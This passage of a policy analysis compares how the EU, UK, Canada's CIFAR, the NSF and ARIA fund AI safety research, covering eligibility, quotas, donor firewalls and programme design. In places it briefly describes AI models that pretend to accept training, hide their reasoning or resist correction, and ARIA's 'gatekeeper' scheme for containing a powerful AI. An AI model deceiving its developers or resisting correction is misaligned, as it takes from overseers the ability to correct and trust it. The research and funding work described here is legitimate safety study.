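Chinese organisations have lost most of this access. Science Business' *Here's how EU research participation rules are changing, starting this year* (2026) reported that the EU barred them from projects close to the market in 2023, and from most other research, including all research on digital technology, in 2026. They can still join some projects on subjects such as biodiversity, climate and democracy. The European Commission argues that Chinese law and industrial policy encourage the unwanted transfer of intellectual property, and that talks with China on fairer terms have made little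 progress. It is also concerned about China's policy of combining civil and military research. Organisations in Russia and Belarus cannot take part at all because of the invasion of Ukraine.

Excluding China has a particular drawback for AI safety. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and its companies build some of the world's most capable models. Yet a Chinese university can't normally join a European digital project on keeping such models under control, even if it covers its own costs.

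The EU's current call on AI safety is narrower still. It opened on 17 November 2026, closes on 18 March 2027 and offers €44 million to a single project, according to *EU Frontier AI Initiative*, a page run by Ideal-ist, a network of advisers on EU digital funding. The winners must train a frontier model and study how to make such models safer and cheaper to run. The safety research could include detecting models that only pretend to accept their training or that hide their real reasoning.

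Participants must come from the EU, Iceland, Norway, Canada, Israel, South Korea, New Zealand, Switzerland, the UK or Japan. The Commission added Japan six days after the call opened. The United States is not on the list, so Stanford, for example, could not take part. Excluding American institutions fits the call's purpose of giving Europe a "sovereign" frontier model, but it is harder to justify for the safety research. Europe would gain nothing by keeping American researchers away from a method for detecting deception.

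A competition on this scale is also slow. The Commission may take five months after the deadline to choose a winner and another three to sign the grant, so work may not start until late 2027. AISI had planned for work on the systemic grants to start ten weeks after the deadline.

### What a domestic lead costs in talent

Nobody has run the same competition with and without requiring a domestic lead, so the loss of talent is difficult to measure. The Alignment Project's teams outside Britain give some idea of who might be missing. Under the rules of the Systemic AI Safety Grants, they would have had six weeks to find a British lead and could have received at most £60,000.

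The best evidence on the cap comes from UKRI's review, which covers 9,421 applications to the three councils over five years. Of these, 17% included an international co-lead. Applications with an international co-lead succeeded about as often as the rest, at 19% compared with 20%, so reviewers do not seem to have marked them down. The gap was wider in social science, at 14% compared with 18%.

Few teams came near the limit. Of the 301 successful projects with an international co-lead, 188 budgeted money for one. On average, these 188 spent 13% of the grant on international co-leads, and 82% of them spent less than 20%. If the other 113 projects spent nothing abroad, the average for all 301 was about 8%. Some of these projects were exempt from the limit because they had partners in poorer countries.

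These figures leave out anyone who never applied because they needed more than the 30% cap allows. Most of the project leads who answered UKRI's survey wanted a higher cap or none, and about a quarter thought the current cap was right. But nearly everyone UKRI consulted had used the scheme, and people who benefit from a scheme tend to favour expanding it.

The cap probably matters least to partners at wealthy universities. Three quarters of the co-leads in richer countries had another source of support for the project, usually their own institution, while more than 40% of those in poorer countries had no other support. A flat cap therefore favours partners who are already well funded, which is a drawback for a programme meant to find people it has overlooked.

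Being unable to lead may be a bigger loss than the money. Several co-leads from poorer countries told UKRI that they should be able to lead projects, and one of them was co-leading a study that grew out of their own PhD. A British project lead described partners who could not become co-leads because there was no time to register them before the deadline. The team tried to treat them as equals, but they "were not integrated in the team as effectively". The same could easily happen in a competition that is open for six weeks.

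Some British scientists worry that international co-leads take money out of the country. So far, co-leads abroad have received less than 1.8% of what each of the three councils spent on these grants, so UKRI could probably raise the cap without much effect on British research. Dropping the requirement for a British lead would be a bigger change, since whole grants could then go abroad.

Requiring a domestic lead probably excludes few good applicants for studies of British courts or hospitals, because a team from abroad would need a British partner anyway. But in research on how AI agents behave in games, it excludes people who need only funding from Britain. AISI could have limited the rule to projects that depended on access to British institutions, but it applied the rule to all projects.

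### What the security checks catch

The British host of a systemic grant had to confirm that its partners abroad were eligible, sign agreements with them and follow UKRI's Trusted Research and Innovation guidance on security in international collaboration. It did not have to show evidence of these checks when it applied. UKRI relied on its ordinary audits to find out whether the host had done them properly.

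The weakness of this arrangement is that a university has to judge a partner it has already chosen. It may know the partner well, but because it wants the grant, it also has a reason not to examine the partner too closely.

Neither UKRI's policy nor its review gives figures for how many partners hosts have turned down or how many projects UKRI has stopped on security grounds. Low numbers would be hard to interpret anyway, because they could mean that there were few threats, that the checks missed them or that risky partners never applied.

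Universities told UKRI that the checks on foreign partners required them to examine legal documents in several languages, and that they could not tell who would pay for translation. British rules on modern slavery and safeguarding often had no equivalent abroad, and agreeing on them took time and tact. Universities also said that the checks could damage relations with partners, though no more than in other international work. The three councils regarded their own extra work as minor but expected new security requirements to add to it.

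The EU does more of the checking itself. In its current AI safety call, every member of a team must declare who controls it. If an organisation is in an eligible country but has an owner in an ineligible one, it must offer a guarantee that the project will not harm the EU's strategic interests. Both the Commission and the organisation's own government must approve the guarantee, or the organisation must leave the team. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but has an American parent company, so it would need approval from the Commission and the British government. Organisations under Chinese control cannot offer a guarantee.

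These checks could reveal a foreign owner that a university might miss, but not a careless partner with an acceptable owner or an employee who copies files. When the funder expects researchers to publish, as in the systemic grants, the checks can protect confidential data and information about weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, but not the published results.

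## The case for reserving places for particular disciplines: Canada's programme

Canada's programme also requires project leads to be based in Canada. A competition that CIFAR opened in October 2025 further required the main lead to have expertise in the social sciences or humanities. A computer scientist could serve only as the second of two leads or as a collaborator.

### What a technical competition might miss

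In its call for proposals, CIFAR argues that AI systems increasingly deal with complex cultural material, and that this requires the interpretive skills of humanists and social scientists. It adds that AI is already part of society, so reducing its risks requires knowledge of institutions, moral reasoning and earlier technologies. CIFAR wants this knowledge to shape how developers train and test models, and the laws that govern them.

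*CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) describes a project involving Nigerian Pidgin English, which more than 140 million people speak. Language models trained on standard English often mistake it for offensive language, so a filter meant to protect users may censor people for speaking normally. Engineers can't measure how often this happens until someone who knows the language has judged which sentences are offensive.

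The example shows that the knowledge is useful, but the case for reserving places also assumes that people who have it would stay out of an open competition or lose in it. CIFAR does not state this assumption in its call, but its first round of grants gives it some support. Brooks (2025) reported in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* that all ten projects included a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, one of the researchers CIFAR supports at the country's three national AI institutes. Nearly all of these chairs were technical researchers. Only Gillian Hadfield's project, on how AI agents reason about social norms, clearly drew on the social sciences.

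The argument also depends on which risks a funder wants to address. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the programme chose to begin with known and emerging risks, such as deepfakes, misinformation and bias, rather than the possibility that AI could threaten humanity's survival. A political scientist can contribute a lot to research on misinformation, but a funder mainly worried about models that deceive their own developers would have less reason to put a political scientist in charge.

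### How CIFAR runs the research

The Canadian AI Safety Institute started with C$50 million over five years and has two research streams, according to the *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, which houses the institute. In one stream, the National Research Council works on projects the government chooses, such as deepfake detection. CIFAR runs the other, for projects that researchers propose, under an agreement with the department.

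The programme's scientific co-directors are Nicolas Papernot, who works on computer security and privacy, and Catherine Régis, a law professor. The council that advises CIFAR had nine other members when Brooks (2025) listed them in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*. Five worked in computing or AI engineering, three held policy or management posts, and Geoffrey Rockwell was the only humanities scholar.

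This council and outside experts judged the competition for social scientists and humanists. CIFAR had reserved places for these disciplines among the applicants but not among the judges, though some of the outside experts may have come from them. Sheila McIlraith, who joined the council in February 2025, received one of the first ten grants that June. CIFAR did not explain in its announcement of the grants how it handled this conflict of interest.

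By the end of March 2026, CIFAR had announced four sets of awards.

| Awards | Announced | Projects | Money for each | Main fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Catalyst grants | June 2025 | 10 | C$100,000 for one year | Computer science |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | C$700,000 over two years | Computing, law, language |
| Canadian projects in the Alignment Project | February 2026 | 4 | C$165,000 for one year | Game theory, statistics, physics |
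| Sociotechnical Catalyst Projects | March 2026 | 8 | Up to C$140,000 over two years | Economics, politics, psychology, sociology |

Together they come to a little over C$4 million, with about a quarter of it for the sociotechnical projects. Each of the first Catalyst grants also paid for up to two postdoctoral researchers, because CIFAR wanted to train people as well as produce results.

Solution Networks are larger teams that have to build something people can use. Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and the legal scholar Maura Grossman direct the first, which is making a free tool to help courts spot fake evidence. Its users will include people without a lawyer, so Grossman wants it to be easy to use and to show when its results are uncertain. The second is the project on Nigerian Pidgin. Three of its six members work at Nigerian universities, and Canada's International Development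 Research Centre pays part of the cost.

For these teams, CIFAR requires a mix of fields but doesn't specify who must lead. Under CIFAR's standing rules, each network needs at least one computer or data scientist and one expert in AI law, ethics or policy. A further call, for up to three networks, closed in April 2026. Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR* (2026) describes the call's two streams. Teams working on AI-generated content had to include both a technical expert and someone from law, the social sciences or the humanities, and most members had to be based in Canada. Teams working on AI safety in poorer countries needed a member in the region where people would use the result. In both streams, CIFAR ruled out proposals that were purely technical or aimed mainly to advance an academic field.

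### How much a mixed team was worth

The sociotechnical call was open for six weeks, until 14 November 2025. Applicants could ask for up to C$70,000 a year for two years. This was less per year than the first Catalyst grants, but possibly more in total. CIFAR strongly encouraged applicants to work with technical researchers and offered to help find some. A historian who knew no computer scientists could therefore get help before applying, whereas the Alignment Project offered such help only after applicants reached the shortlist.

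CIFAR based 35% of the score on potential societal impact, 25% on originality and significance, 15% on the excellence of the applicants, 15% on feasibility and 10% on the multidisciplinarity of the team.

Multidisciplinarity makes up only 10% of the total score, so it has little effect unless proposals are nearly tied on the other four criteria. Suppose a team of economists scores 9 out of 10 on each of those four and 2 on multidisciplinarity. Its total is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3. A team of economists and computer scientists that scores 8 on each of the four and 10 on multidisciplinarity gets 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2 and ranks below the economists. One extra point on each of the other four criteria adds as much to the total as nine extra points on multidisciplinarity.

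Near-ties may be common around the cut-off, and a mixed team might also gain on feasibility, since CIFAR considered the team's expertise there as well. But the rule about who could lead mattered far more than the weight, because it applied before scoring. Under that rule, a sociologist could win alone, but a computer scientist whose second lead was a sociologist was ineligible.

### The eight projects

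CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects but chose eight. They share just over C$1 million, so the average grant must be close to the maximum of C$140,000.

The largest team Davidson lists, led by Jean-François Godbout of the Université de Montréal and Mila, is testing whether AI can correct false beliefs among English- and French-speaking Canadians. Its partners include two researchers at Cornell University in the United States, one at the AI safety non-profit FAR.AI, and one at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models.

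Victoria Lemieux of the University of British Columbia is working with First Nations University, a member of the Secwepemc Nation and the company Nationsfirst Technologies on how Indigenous communities could govern AI. They combine the economist Elinor Ostrom's work on how communities manage shared resources with the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace. A third team, from Waterloo and Cornell, is designing ways for the public to influence how models behave, including quadratic voting. Under this method, each extra vote on the same question uses more of a voter's credits than the last, so people use their votes on the questions they care about most.

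Each of the other five projects involves only one university. At British Columbia, economists and computer scientists are studying how to certify AI for particular professional roles. At Toronto, Matt Ratto and Zhijing Jin want to build knowledge of social norms and institutions into AI agents, and Semra Sevi and Can Mekik are comparing the political influence of repeated chatbot conversations with that of a single one. Michael Inzlicht, also at Toronto and the only person named on his project, is studying how a chatbot's apparent empathy affects medical judgement. Two researchers at Waterloo are testing whether a second AI system can detect and neutralise biased information during public consultations.

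Two of the eight projects include people abroad and two include companies. CIFAR required the leads to hold posts at Canadian universities but let their collaborators work anywhere. This rule is looser than the British cap on spending abroad, although CIFAR pays the money to the Canadian leads, and the grants are too small to support much work in another country.

### Canadian money in a worldwide fund

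Canada joined the Alignment Project in July 2025 through a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute. According to *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025), Canada's contribution of up to C$1 million, provided through CIFAR, was for Canadian research. Canada could therefore use a worldwide competition to find projects without paying for research in other countries.

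CIFAR announced four projects in February 2026, each with C$165,000 for one year, computing resources and expert advice. The grants total C$660,000. CIFAR may extend the projects for a second year, but the rest of the C$1 million would cover full extensions for only two.

Jin, who also works with Ratto on the sociotechnical project, is using game theory to look for guarantees about how groups of AI agents will behave. At the University of Alberta, Linglong Kong is studying whether corrective training can fix a model that resists it, and Bei Jiang is estimating the chance of failures too rare to appear in ordinary tests. Yonatan Kahn, at Toronto, is generating data from simulated particle physics. Researchers know the structure of this data in advance, so they can check what a model has learned from it.

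None of the four is a social science or humanities project. This fits the idea that researchers in those fields need an invitation, but it's weak evidence because the Alignment Project's questions were mainly technical.

Canada and Britain renewed their partnership on AI security on 13 October 2026, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026).

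### New people or new labels?

A quota can fail even when every place goes to the right discipline, because researchers may relabel their existing work as AI safety and the funder may then count them as newcomers.

The names do suggest a change in who was funded. Only two of the eight sociotechnical projects include a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, compared with all ten in the first round. None of the 24 people on the eight projects held one of the first ten grants. Only one of them, Elliot Creager of the Waterloo and Cornell team, appears among the Catalyst awards that CIFAR lists from 2022 to 2024, for a shared 2024 grant to work on auditing AI.

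The disciplinary rule may not be the only reason new people joined. Each of the first ten projects included a chair, which suggests that the earlier call required or favoured chairs. If so, dropping that preference would have brought in new names by itself. People new to CIFAR are also not necessarily new to AI. Godbout already belonged to Mila, and the partners at FAR.AI and Goodfire work in AI research.

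It is harder to tell whether the collaborations are new. CIFAR's general AI Catalyst Grants have required at least two leads, at different institutions, who had not worked together before, according to the University of Guelph's *CIFAR AI Catalyst Grants*. The sociotechnical call had no such rule. The five projects within one university could not have met it, though colleagues on the same campus may still be working together for the first time.

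The research questions are better evidence that the call added something. The first round included a tool for detecting foreign influence campaigns and a way to protect search systems from false information. The new persuasion projects study how talking to a chatbot for weeks affects voters, which nobody can learn from the model alone. A political scientist who already studied persuasion and now studies chatbots may have relabelled some of the work, but has also brought a method that the first round lacked.

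Inzlicht's project, "Performative empathy and deceptive alignment", is a more doubtful case. In AI safety research, deceptive alignment usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims so that they will not correct it. CIFAR uses the term in its summary for artificial care that leads patients to trust it too much. That is a real risk, and a psychologist is well placed to study it, but it is a different problem.

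The call made its strongest argument for the "qualitative, interpretive, and humanistic disciplines", but these gained least. Four of the eight projects rely on experiments with people, and two on economic theory. None addresses the call's questions about the history of nuclear power or aviation. Economists needed a reserved place less, since Bergemann and Morris won an Alignment Project grant using the same kind of mathematics as the Waterloo and Cornell team. If CIFAR wants historians and philosophers, it may have to name them in the rules and put more of them on the council.

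A separate competition can also leave the rest of the budget as technical as before. In December 2026 the government gave the institute C$2 million for cybersecurity research (Global News, *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board*, 2026), about twice what the sociotechnical round had received. Canada and Germany together gave LawZero C$300 million for its technical work (BetaKit, *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*). The federal AI strategy of June 2026 pledged C$50 million for the institute (McLauchlan, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*, 2026), so there is room for more sociotechnical work if ministers want it.

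CIFAR could learn much more about the quota from the applicants it rejected than from its grantees, who have to report after their first year, around spring 2027, and again when they finish. If applicants who narrowly missed a grant have by then done much the same research with other money, CIFAR mostly paid for work that would have happened anyway. If they have gone back to subjects unrelated to AI, the reserved places probably did bring people into the field.

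## The case for taking private money without giving it a vote: the NSF programme

AI companies and philanthropies have money that a public funder of safety research could use, and the companies also have computing power, the most advanced models, and engineers who know how those models work. But both care about what researchers find. A company would prefer to learn that its training methods make a model safe. A philanthropy usually has firm views on which risks deserve attention, even though it has no product to protect.

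NSF took private money for its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme and kept the donors out of the decisions. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant for NSF to pass on to research projects. That was a quarter of the $20 million NSF planned to award over two rounds in 2023 and 2024.

*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) argues that safety is a good subject for academics with government funding because companies find it hard to make money from and so give it a lower priority. The report came out of a February 2025 meeting of the programme's grantees and other researchers at the University of Pennsylvania, most of them academics who stood to gain from such funding. The argument is weaker for failures that cost a company customers, such as a bank's chatbot inventing account balances, and stronger for harms to people who never bought the product. If the argument is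 right, it also counts against letting companies choose the projects, because they would probably choose the kinds of safety work they already value.

### Who could apply, and for how much

NSF accepted proposals only from American universities and colleges, including community colleges, and from American non-profits with a direct link to research or education, such as museums, observatories and research laboratories. A university that wanted to spend part of its grant at a branch campus abroad had to explain why the work could not be done at its American campus. Companies could not apply, but their staff could help. NSF asked applicants to list everyone involved in a project, and its sample list included an unpaid collaborator from a corporation.

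NSF offered two sizes of grant. Foundation Projects could receive up to $800,000 over three years. Synergy Projects could receive up to $1.5 million over four years, and had to include experiments on a real system with machine learning built into it. NSF planned up to five Foundation and four Synergy awards in each round. At the maximum sizes, these would total $10 million, the full budget for one round.

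A person could join only one proposal per round and hold at most two awards over the life of the programme, although a university could submit any number of proposals. NSF also prohibited applicants from offering to share the cost, so a university with a large endowment or a corporate sponsor could not improve its chances by promising extra money.

### How the firewall worked

NSF ran the review and made every decision. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures could observe the review and read the proposals, the panels' summaries and the individual reviews, but they could not see the reviewers' names.

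Hiding reviewers' names from the donor matters in a small field. Open Philanthropy funded so much technical safety research that many people qualified to review a proposal might one day want a grant from it. If reviewers had expected Open Philanthropy to read their signed reviews, they might have hesitated to criticise projects it was likely to favour.

NSF also barred the donors' employees from taking part in any proposal, even as unpaid collaborators or by writing a letter of support. Otherwise, an applicant could have submitted a letter from the donors, who were paying a quarter of the cost. But the rule applied only to employees, so researchers who already had grants from Open Philanthropy could compete, and reviewers may well have known whose work it liked.

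NSF shared the grantees' annual and final reports with the donors, and grantees had to acknowledge the donors in their publications. Rejected applicants received their full reviews without the reviewers' names, which is more than the Alignment Project gave its own rejected applicants.

The firewall kept the donors out of project selection, but it did not cover the choice of subject. NSF wrote that the programme built on the "joint goals" of the three partners, so the donors probably had some say in what the competition was for. Parts of the call resemble the concerns of people who worry about advanced AI. NSF invited methods for inspecting the internal logic of trained models, and its list of dangerous failures included systems that competently pursue the wrong objective. A donor who has helped define the subject has already had some influence on the results, and so has less need to vote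 on each proposal.

### The awards

In the first round, NSF spent $10.9 million on eleven projects, slightly more than the nine projects and $10 million it had planned. Its announcement lists fifteen institutions, all of them universities or parts of universities. Six of the projects involved two or three institutions, but none had a company or foreign partner listed.

Most of the projects were about machines that move or control something. At Princeton, researchers set out to build a monitor that watches a robot or self-driving car and intervenes when necessary. Virginia Tech and the University of California, Berkeley, worked on power systems in rare or unexpected events. The University of Virginia planned to look for unusual but realistic traffic situations that make self-driving software fail, then improve the software so that it does not fail the same way again. Only two projects, one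 at Harvard and one run jointly by UCLA and the University of Illinois, dealt mainly with AI that generates text or other content. The Harvard project was on mathematically grounded checks and fail-safes for systems such as ChatGPT.

The first grants are only now ending. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, a project by Augusta University and the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, tests safety assessments on small autonomous vehicles. Augusta's $270,913 share has a listed end date of 30 November 2026.

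The second round is harder to describe, because its awards are scattered across the websites of the winners.

- The largest of those with a published amount went to New Hampshire. According to the University of New Hampshire's *Learning Safe Policy from Human Demonstrations to Support Robot-Assisted Aging-in-Place*, NSF awarded $1,499,417, which is $583 below the limit, for work on robots that help older people stay in their own homes.
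- Illinois received $800,000 for research on the safety of large language models, as reported by Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*.
- Georgia Tech's *AE Professor’s Research Aims to Improve Decision-Making in Artificial Intelligence* reports $400,000 for its part of a collaborative project that combines control theory with machine learning.
- Purdue is testing and repairing self-driving software in traffic where vehicles nearly collide. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who work on computer-controlled physical systems, lists the project as running until September 2027.

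The three published amounts total $2.7 million, just over a quarter of the round if NSF spent the $10 million it had planned.

The awards suggest what the donors gave up by not having a vote. Open Philanthropy recorded its grant under its work on potential risks from advanced AI. Yet according to *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI*, most of the people NSF funded came from control theory, the study of computer-controlled physical systems, or formal methods, which use mathematical proof to check that a system meets its specification. The organisers invited specialists in language models and learning theory to the workshop partly to make up for this. A donor with a vote might have asked for more projects on language models and fewer on vehicles. The awards went mostly to vehicle projects, which is weak evidence that the donors did not influence the selection, though they may have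 been content with proofs of safety in any kind of system.

### What NSF has run since

NSF announced only two deadlines, and the programme ended after them. Its NSF page is now labelled "archived". There is no sign of a successor, although the workshop report called for an AI safety research programme that would bring the different fields together.

NSF's more recent spending on AI has had other aims. In July 2026 it made the first awards in a scholarship scheme that trains students in AI and cybersecurity for government jobs, at 14 universities, as MeriTalk's *NSF Announces First CyberAICorps Scholarship for Service Awards* reports. In August it opened 12 calls worth more than $1.5 billion. ExecutiveGov's *NSF Unveils $1.5B in Science & Engineering Funding* describes AI in those calls mainly as a tool for other science. Safety researchers can still apply to NSF's general competitions. The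 two professors at Illinois told Adams that they planned to ask NSF for further support when their grant ended, and they will have to do so through those competitions because the programme that funded them no longer takes applications.

### The Alignment Project's looser rule

The Alignment Project gives its private funders a larger role. Under the guidance the AI Security Institute (AISI) issued for the first round, each funder in the coalition "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". Final funding decisions would then be based on these reviews. At the time, the coalition included Anthropic and Amazon Web Services as well as philanthropies and public bodies.

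| | NSF programme | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Private funders | Open Philanthropy, Good Ventures | AI and cloud companies, philanthropies, investors |
| May they review applications? | They may read them and observe the review | Yes |
| May they score them? | No | Yes, by their own criteria |
| May their staff join a project? | No | The guidance has no rule against it |
| Who decides? | NSF | AISI and its partners |

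There are ordinary reasons for such a rule. CIFAR's contribution was for Canadian research, so someone had to pick out the Canadian proposals. Some private backers offered venture capital, and investors would not buy a stake in a company that a government panel had chosen for them. A coalition that lets each member apply its own conditions can attract money that would not go into a shared fund.

But the same rule applies to companies that build AI, and the guidance has no separate terms for them. It also doesn't explain how much a funder's score counts, or what happens when a funder and the independent panel disagree. If a proposal set out to show that a method one of the companies relies on cannot work, that company could mark it down for reasons unrelated to its quality. The applicants, who received no individual feedback, would not find out.

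### OpenAI's £5.6 million

OpenAI later joined the coalition with $7.5 million (about £5.6 million). It writes in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money does not "influence the existing process" and only increases the number of "already-vetted" projects that the fund can support. This looks inconsistent with a rule that lets every funder score applications.

The dates largely reconcile the two. Applicants had to submit their full proposals by 15 October 2025, and AISI planned to tell them the outcome in November. The UK government announced OpenAI's contribution in February 2026, together with the 60 awards. OpenAI said it chose this fund partly because the fund already had a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. AISI most likely had a ranked list of proposals and too little money to fund them all. At an average of £450,000 a grant, OpenAI's share would pay for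 about twelve more. If so, OpenAI did not score proposals, although it had the right to, or would have had it if it had joined earlier.

OpenAI could still have influenced the selection without changing the process, for example if AISI asked which of the remaining projects it would like to support. Neither organisation has described how AISI matched the money to projects. OpenAI's statement also covers only its own role. Anthropic and Amazon Web Services belonged to the coalition from the start, when they could have scored every shortlisted proposal. In its account of the awards, AISI mentions expert reviewers and a moderation board but doesn't say whether any funders scored proposals. It could settle this by publishing which funders did.

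OpenAI's gift also supports NSF's approach. By its own account, OpenAI gave more than Open Philanthropy had given NSF and asked for no say. This counts against the usual argument for giving donors a say, which is that they will not pay without it.

### What sponsorship does to results

The best evidence that a sponsor's interests affect research comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers for Cochrane, a network that produces systematic reviews of medical evidence. Each paper compared manufacturer-sponsored drug or device studies with studies that had other sponsors.

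Industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). At that ratio, if 50 out of 100 independent studies favoured a drug, about 64 out of 100 sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51), and their conclusions matched their own results less often.

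The sponsored studies did not look worse on the usual measures of quality, and they were better at blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). The difference must therefore come from somewhere else, such as a weak comparison treatment, the way authors interpret the numbers, or a decision not to publish. A reviewer who reads a single proposal would find most of these hard to spot.

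Part of the gap may have causes other than bias. Companies have good reason to pay for trials of drugs they expect to work, and nobody assigned sponsors to studies at random. The comparison with AI safety is also loose, because a drug company often designs the trial and holds the data, whereas OpenAI gave money to a government body that passed it on to universities. The medical evidence is a strong reason to keep a sponsor out of the design, analysis and publication of a study, but a weaker reason to refuse its money when a public body distributes it.

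Research on industry funding in AI has mostly measured how common it is. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2021) searched the public records of computer science faculty at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane and colleagues (2022) studied 100 highly cited papers from two major conferences. The share with at least one company author rose from 24% in 2008–09 to 55% a decade later.

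Neither study compares the findings of researchers who took company money with those of researchers who did not, so neither can show a bias like the one in medicine. They do show that separating donors from reviewers has limits. If half the qualified reviewers have received money from the same few companies, a panel can be sympathetic to those companies even though none of them has a vote. A more direct test would compare safety evaluations of the same model, some paid for by its developer and some by others.

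### The need for access

Companies can reply that their models and computing power matter more than their money. OpenAI argues that companies like itself are uniquely placed to do alignment research that requires the most advanced models and a lot of computing power. On this view, a public funder that limits companies' involvement will fund research on less important systems. The first round of NSF awards, which included work on robots and vehicles, could be an example.

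The Illinois project shows what researchers lose without access. Han Zhao and Tong Zhang are developing measures of whether a language model contradicts itself or makes things up. When they find unsafe behaviour in an open model, whose internal settings anyone can download, they can retrain it. They told Adams that with a closed model they can only change the prompts. They can therefore study the leading American companies' models only from the outside.

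OpenAI itself concedes that companies have no advantage over outsiders in many kinds of useful research, particularly conceptual and theoretical work. Bergemann and Morris, for example, do not need a company's unreleased model to work out how an AI system's memory might affect its incentives. The argument from access applies mainly to experiments on the newest systems.

Computing power is easier to supply without a company's help than access to the inside of a closed model. NSF launched a $100 million programme of regional computing hubs in August 2026, according to ExecutiveGov, and these could reduce researchers' dependence on cloud companies. The hubs can't provide access to closed models' internals, and the Alignment Project's published offer doesn't include it either. The UK AI Security Institute lists cloud computing and credits for using models over the internet, but the credits only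 let researchers send more prompts. Having companies in the project's coalition has therefore not given researchers the access that is supposed to justify the companies' influence.

NSF's firewall would exclude useful research partners if the donor were an AI company. Applicants lost little when NSF barred Open Philanthropy's staff from every proposal, because few of those staff would have been research partners. But a bar on OpenAI's staff would keep out people who know how its models behave during training. Under NSF's rules, a company would have had to choose between giving money and lending engineers, and for most projects on advanced models the engineers would be more useful than the money. A funder could spare companies this choice by keeping a donor's staff out of the proposals and the review but letting them advise researchers after the awards.

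A company that lets researchers study its model also gains influence that no voting rule can remove, because it can withdraw access. A team halfway through a project may hesitate to publish findings that would annoy the company. A public funder has more bargaining power than a single university. Before anyone applies, it can agree with the company which models researchers may use, for how long, and on what grounds the company may withdraw them.

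## The case for a programme director who chooses and changes course: ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme started from a goal, whereas in most public competitions for AI safety research, researchers propose their own projects and the funder chooses among them. The programme's first director, David Dalrymple, had spent years working out how mathematics might guarantee that AI systems are reliable. ARIA divided that problem into parts and looked for teams to work on each.

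ARIA has a programme director choose projects as a set because some technical goals need pieces that fit together. A panel that funds the twenty best proposals might get five excellent ways of checking proofs but nobody to build the model of a power grid that the proofs are about. Reviewers from inside and outside the agency advise but don't decide, and the director has to justify the choices to colleagues.

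ARIA also expects good proposals to be outstanding on some criteria and weaker on others, whereas the Alignment Project wanted applicants to pass all five of its criteria. A director can accept a weakness that another team will make up for, while a panel that judges proposals one at a time has less reason to accept it.

In the programme's mathematical strand, ARIA funded 22 projects to produce a single document. The document is meant to define the languages in which people and AI systems will describe the world, state safety requirements and write proofs. In an ordinary competition, each project would have produced its own papers. The teams include a company, two independent researchers, and universities from Edinburgh to Tallinn. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least eleven of the projects as active and at least seven as closed, though the closed projects may simply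 have reached their planned end.

Three of the 22 are at universities in Italy and Estonia, although ARIA normally wants more than half of a project's costs and staff time to be in the UK. In its 2026 call, ARIA allows exceptions for teams that would benefit the UK enough, and compares them with the next best British proposal. A foreign team could qualify, for example, by supplying a small but essential part that nobody in Britain could supply as well. A foreign team can also lead a project if it sets up in Britain, an option the Systemic AI Safety Grants did not offer.

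### How the parts were to fit together

The original plan was to let people benefit from a powerful AI system without having to trust it. For an electricity grid, for example, engineers would use AI to help them write a mathematical model of the grid, and would set a limit on the probability of a dangerous failure. A powerful AI, isolated in a secure facility, would then design a controller for the grid and a proof that the controller stayed within the limit. A separate program would check the proof. Only the controller would leave the facility, and a simpler backup would take over if the safety checks failed during use. ARIA called this arrangement a "gatekeeper". The proof would apply to the model, so it would hold for the real grid only if the engineers had described the grid well.

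ARIA gave each part of the programme a job and, in most cases, a date for handing work to another part.

| Part | Job | What it would hand over |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Define the mathematical languages | A full specification for the software teams, by September 2026 |
| Software tools | Turn the languages into tools for people and AI | Finished code for the machine learning organisation to maintain, by September 2027 |
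| Sociotechnical | Help affected people decide which risks are acceptable | Ways to set safety requirements, and tests of how the machine learning organisation decides what to release |
| Machine learning | Train AI to write models, proofs and controllers | Approval of the software teams' requirements, by May 2026, and AI for the applications |
| Applications | Try the method on real problems | Measures of the AI's performance, and working products or pilots by the end of 2027 |

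ARIA wanted the six sociotechnical teams to produce procedures, legal frameworks and mathematics that the rest of the programme could use, whereas the social scientists CIFAR funds chose their own questions. Markus Brill of the University of Warwick is studying how to combine people's different preferences about safety. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI is working on AI that follows the law, and Aviv Ovadya of the AI & Democracy Foundation is working on public deliberation about what AI systems should do. Another team, from Birmingham and the CISPA Helmholtz Center in Germany, is looking for ways to verify a system's safety while preserving privacy. One of its members, Mirco Giacobbe, also leads a project in the programme's theory strand.

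ARIA funded nine applications teams in April 2025, two of them led from Oxford, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). An application could need a lot of preparation. For the programme's work on pharmaceutical supply chains, ARIA reports that the start-up HASH interviewed more than 80 people in the industry and built mathematical models of how drugs reach patients.

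### One grant of £18 million

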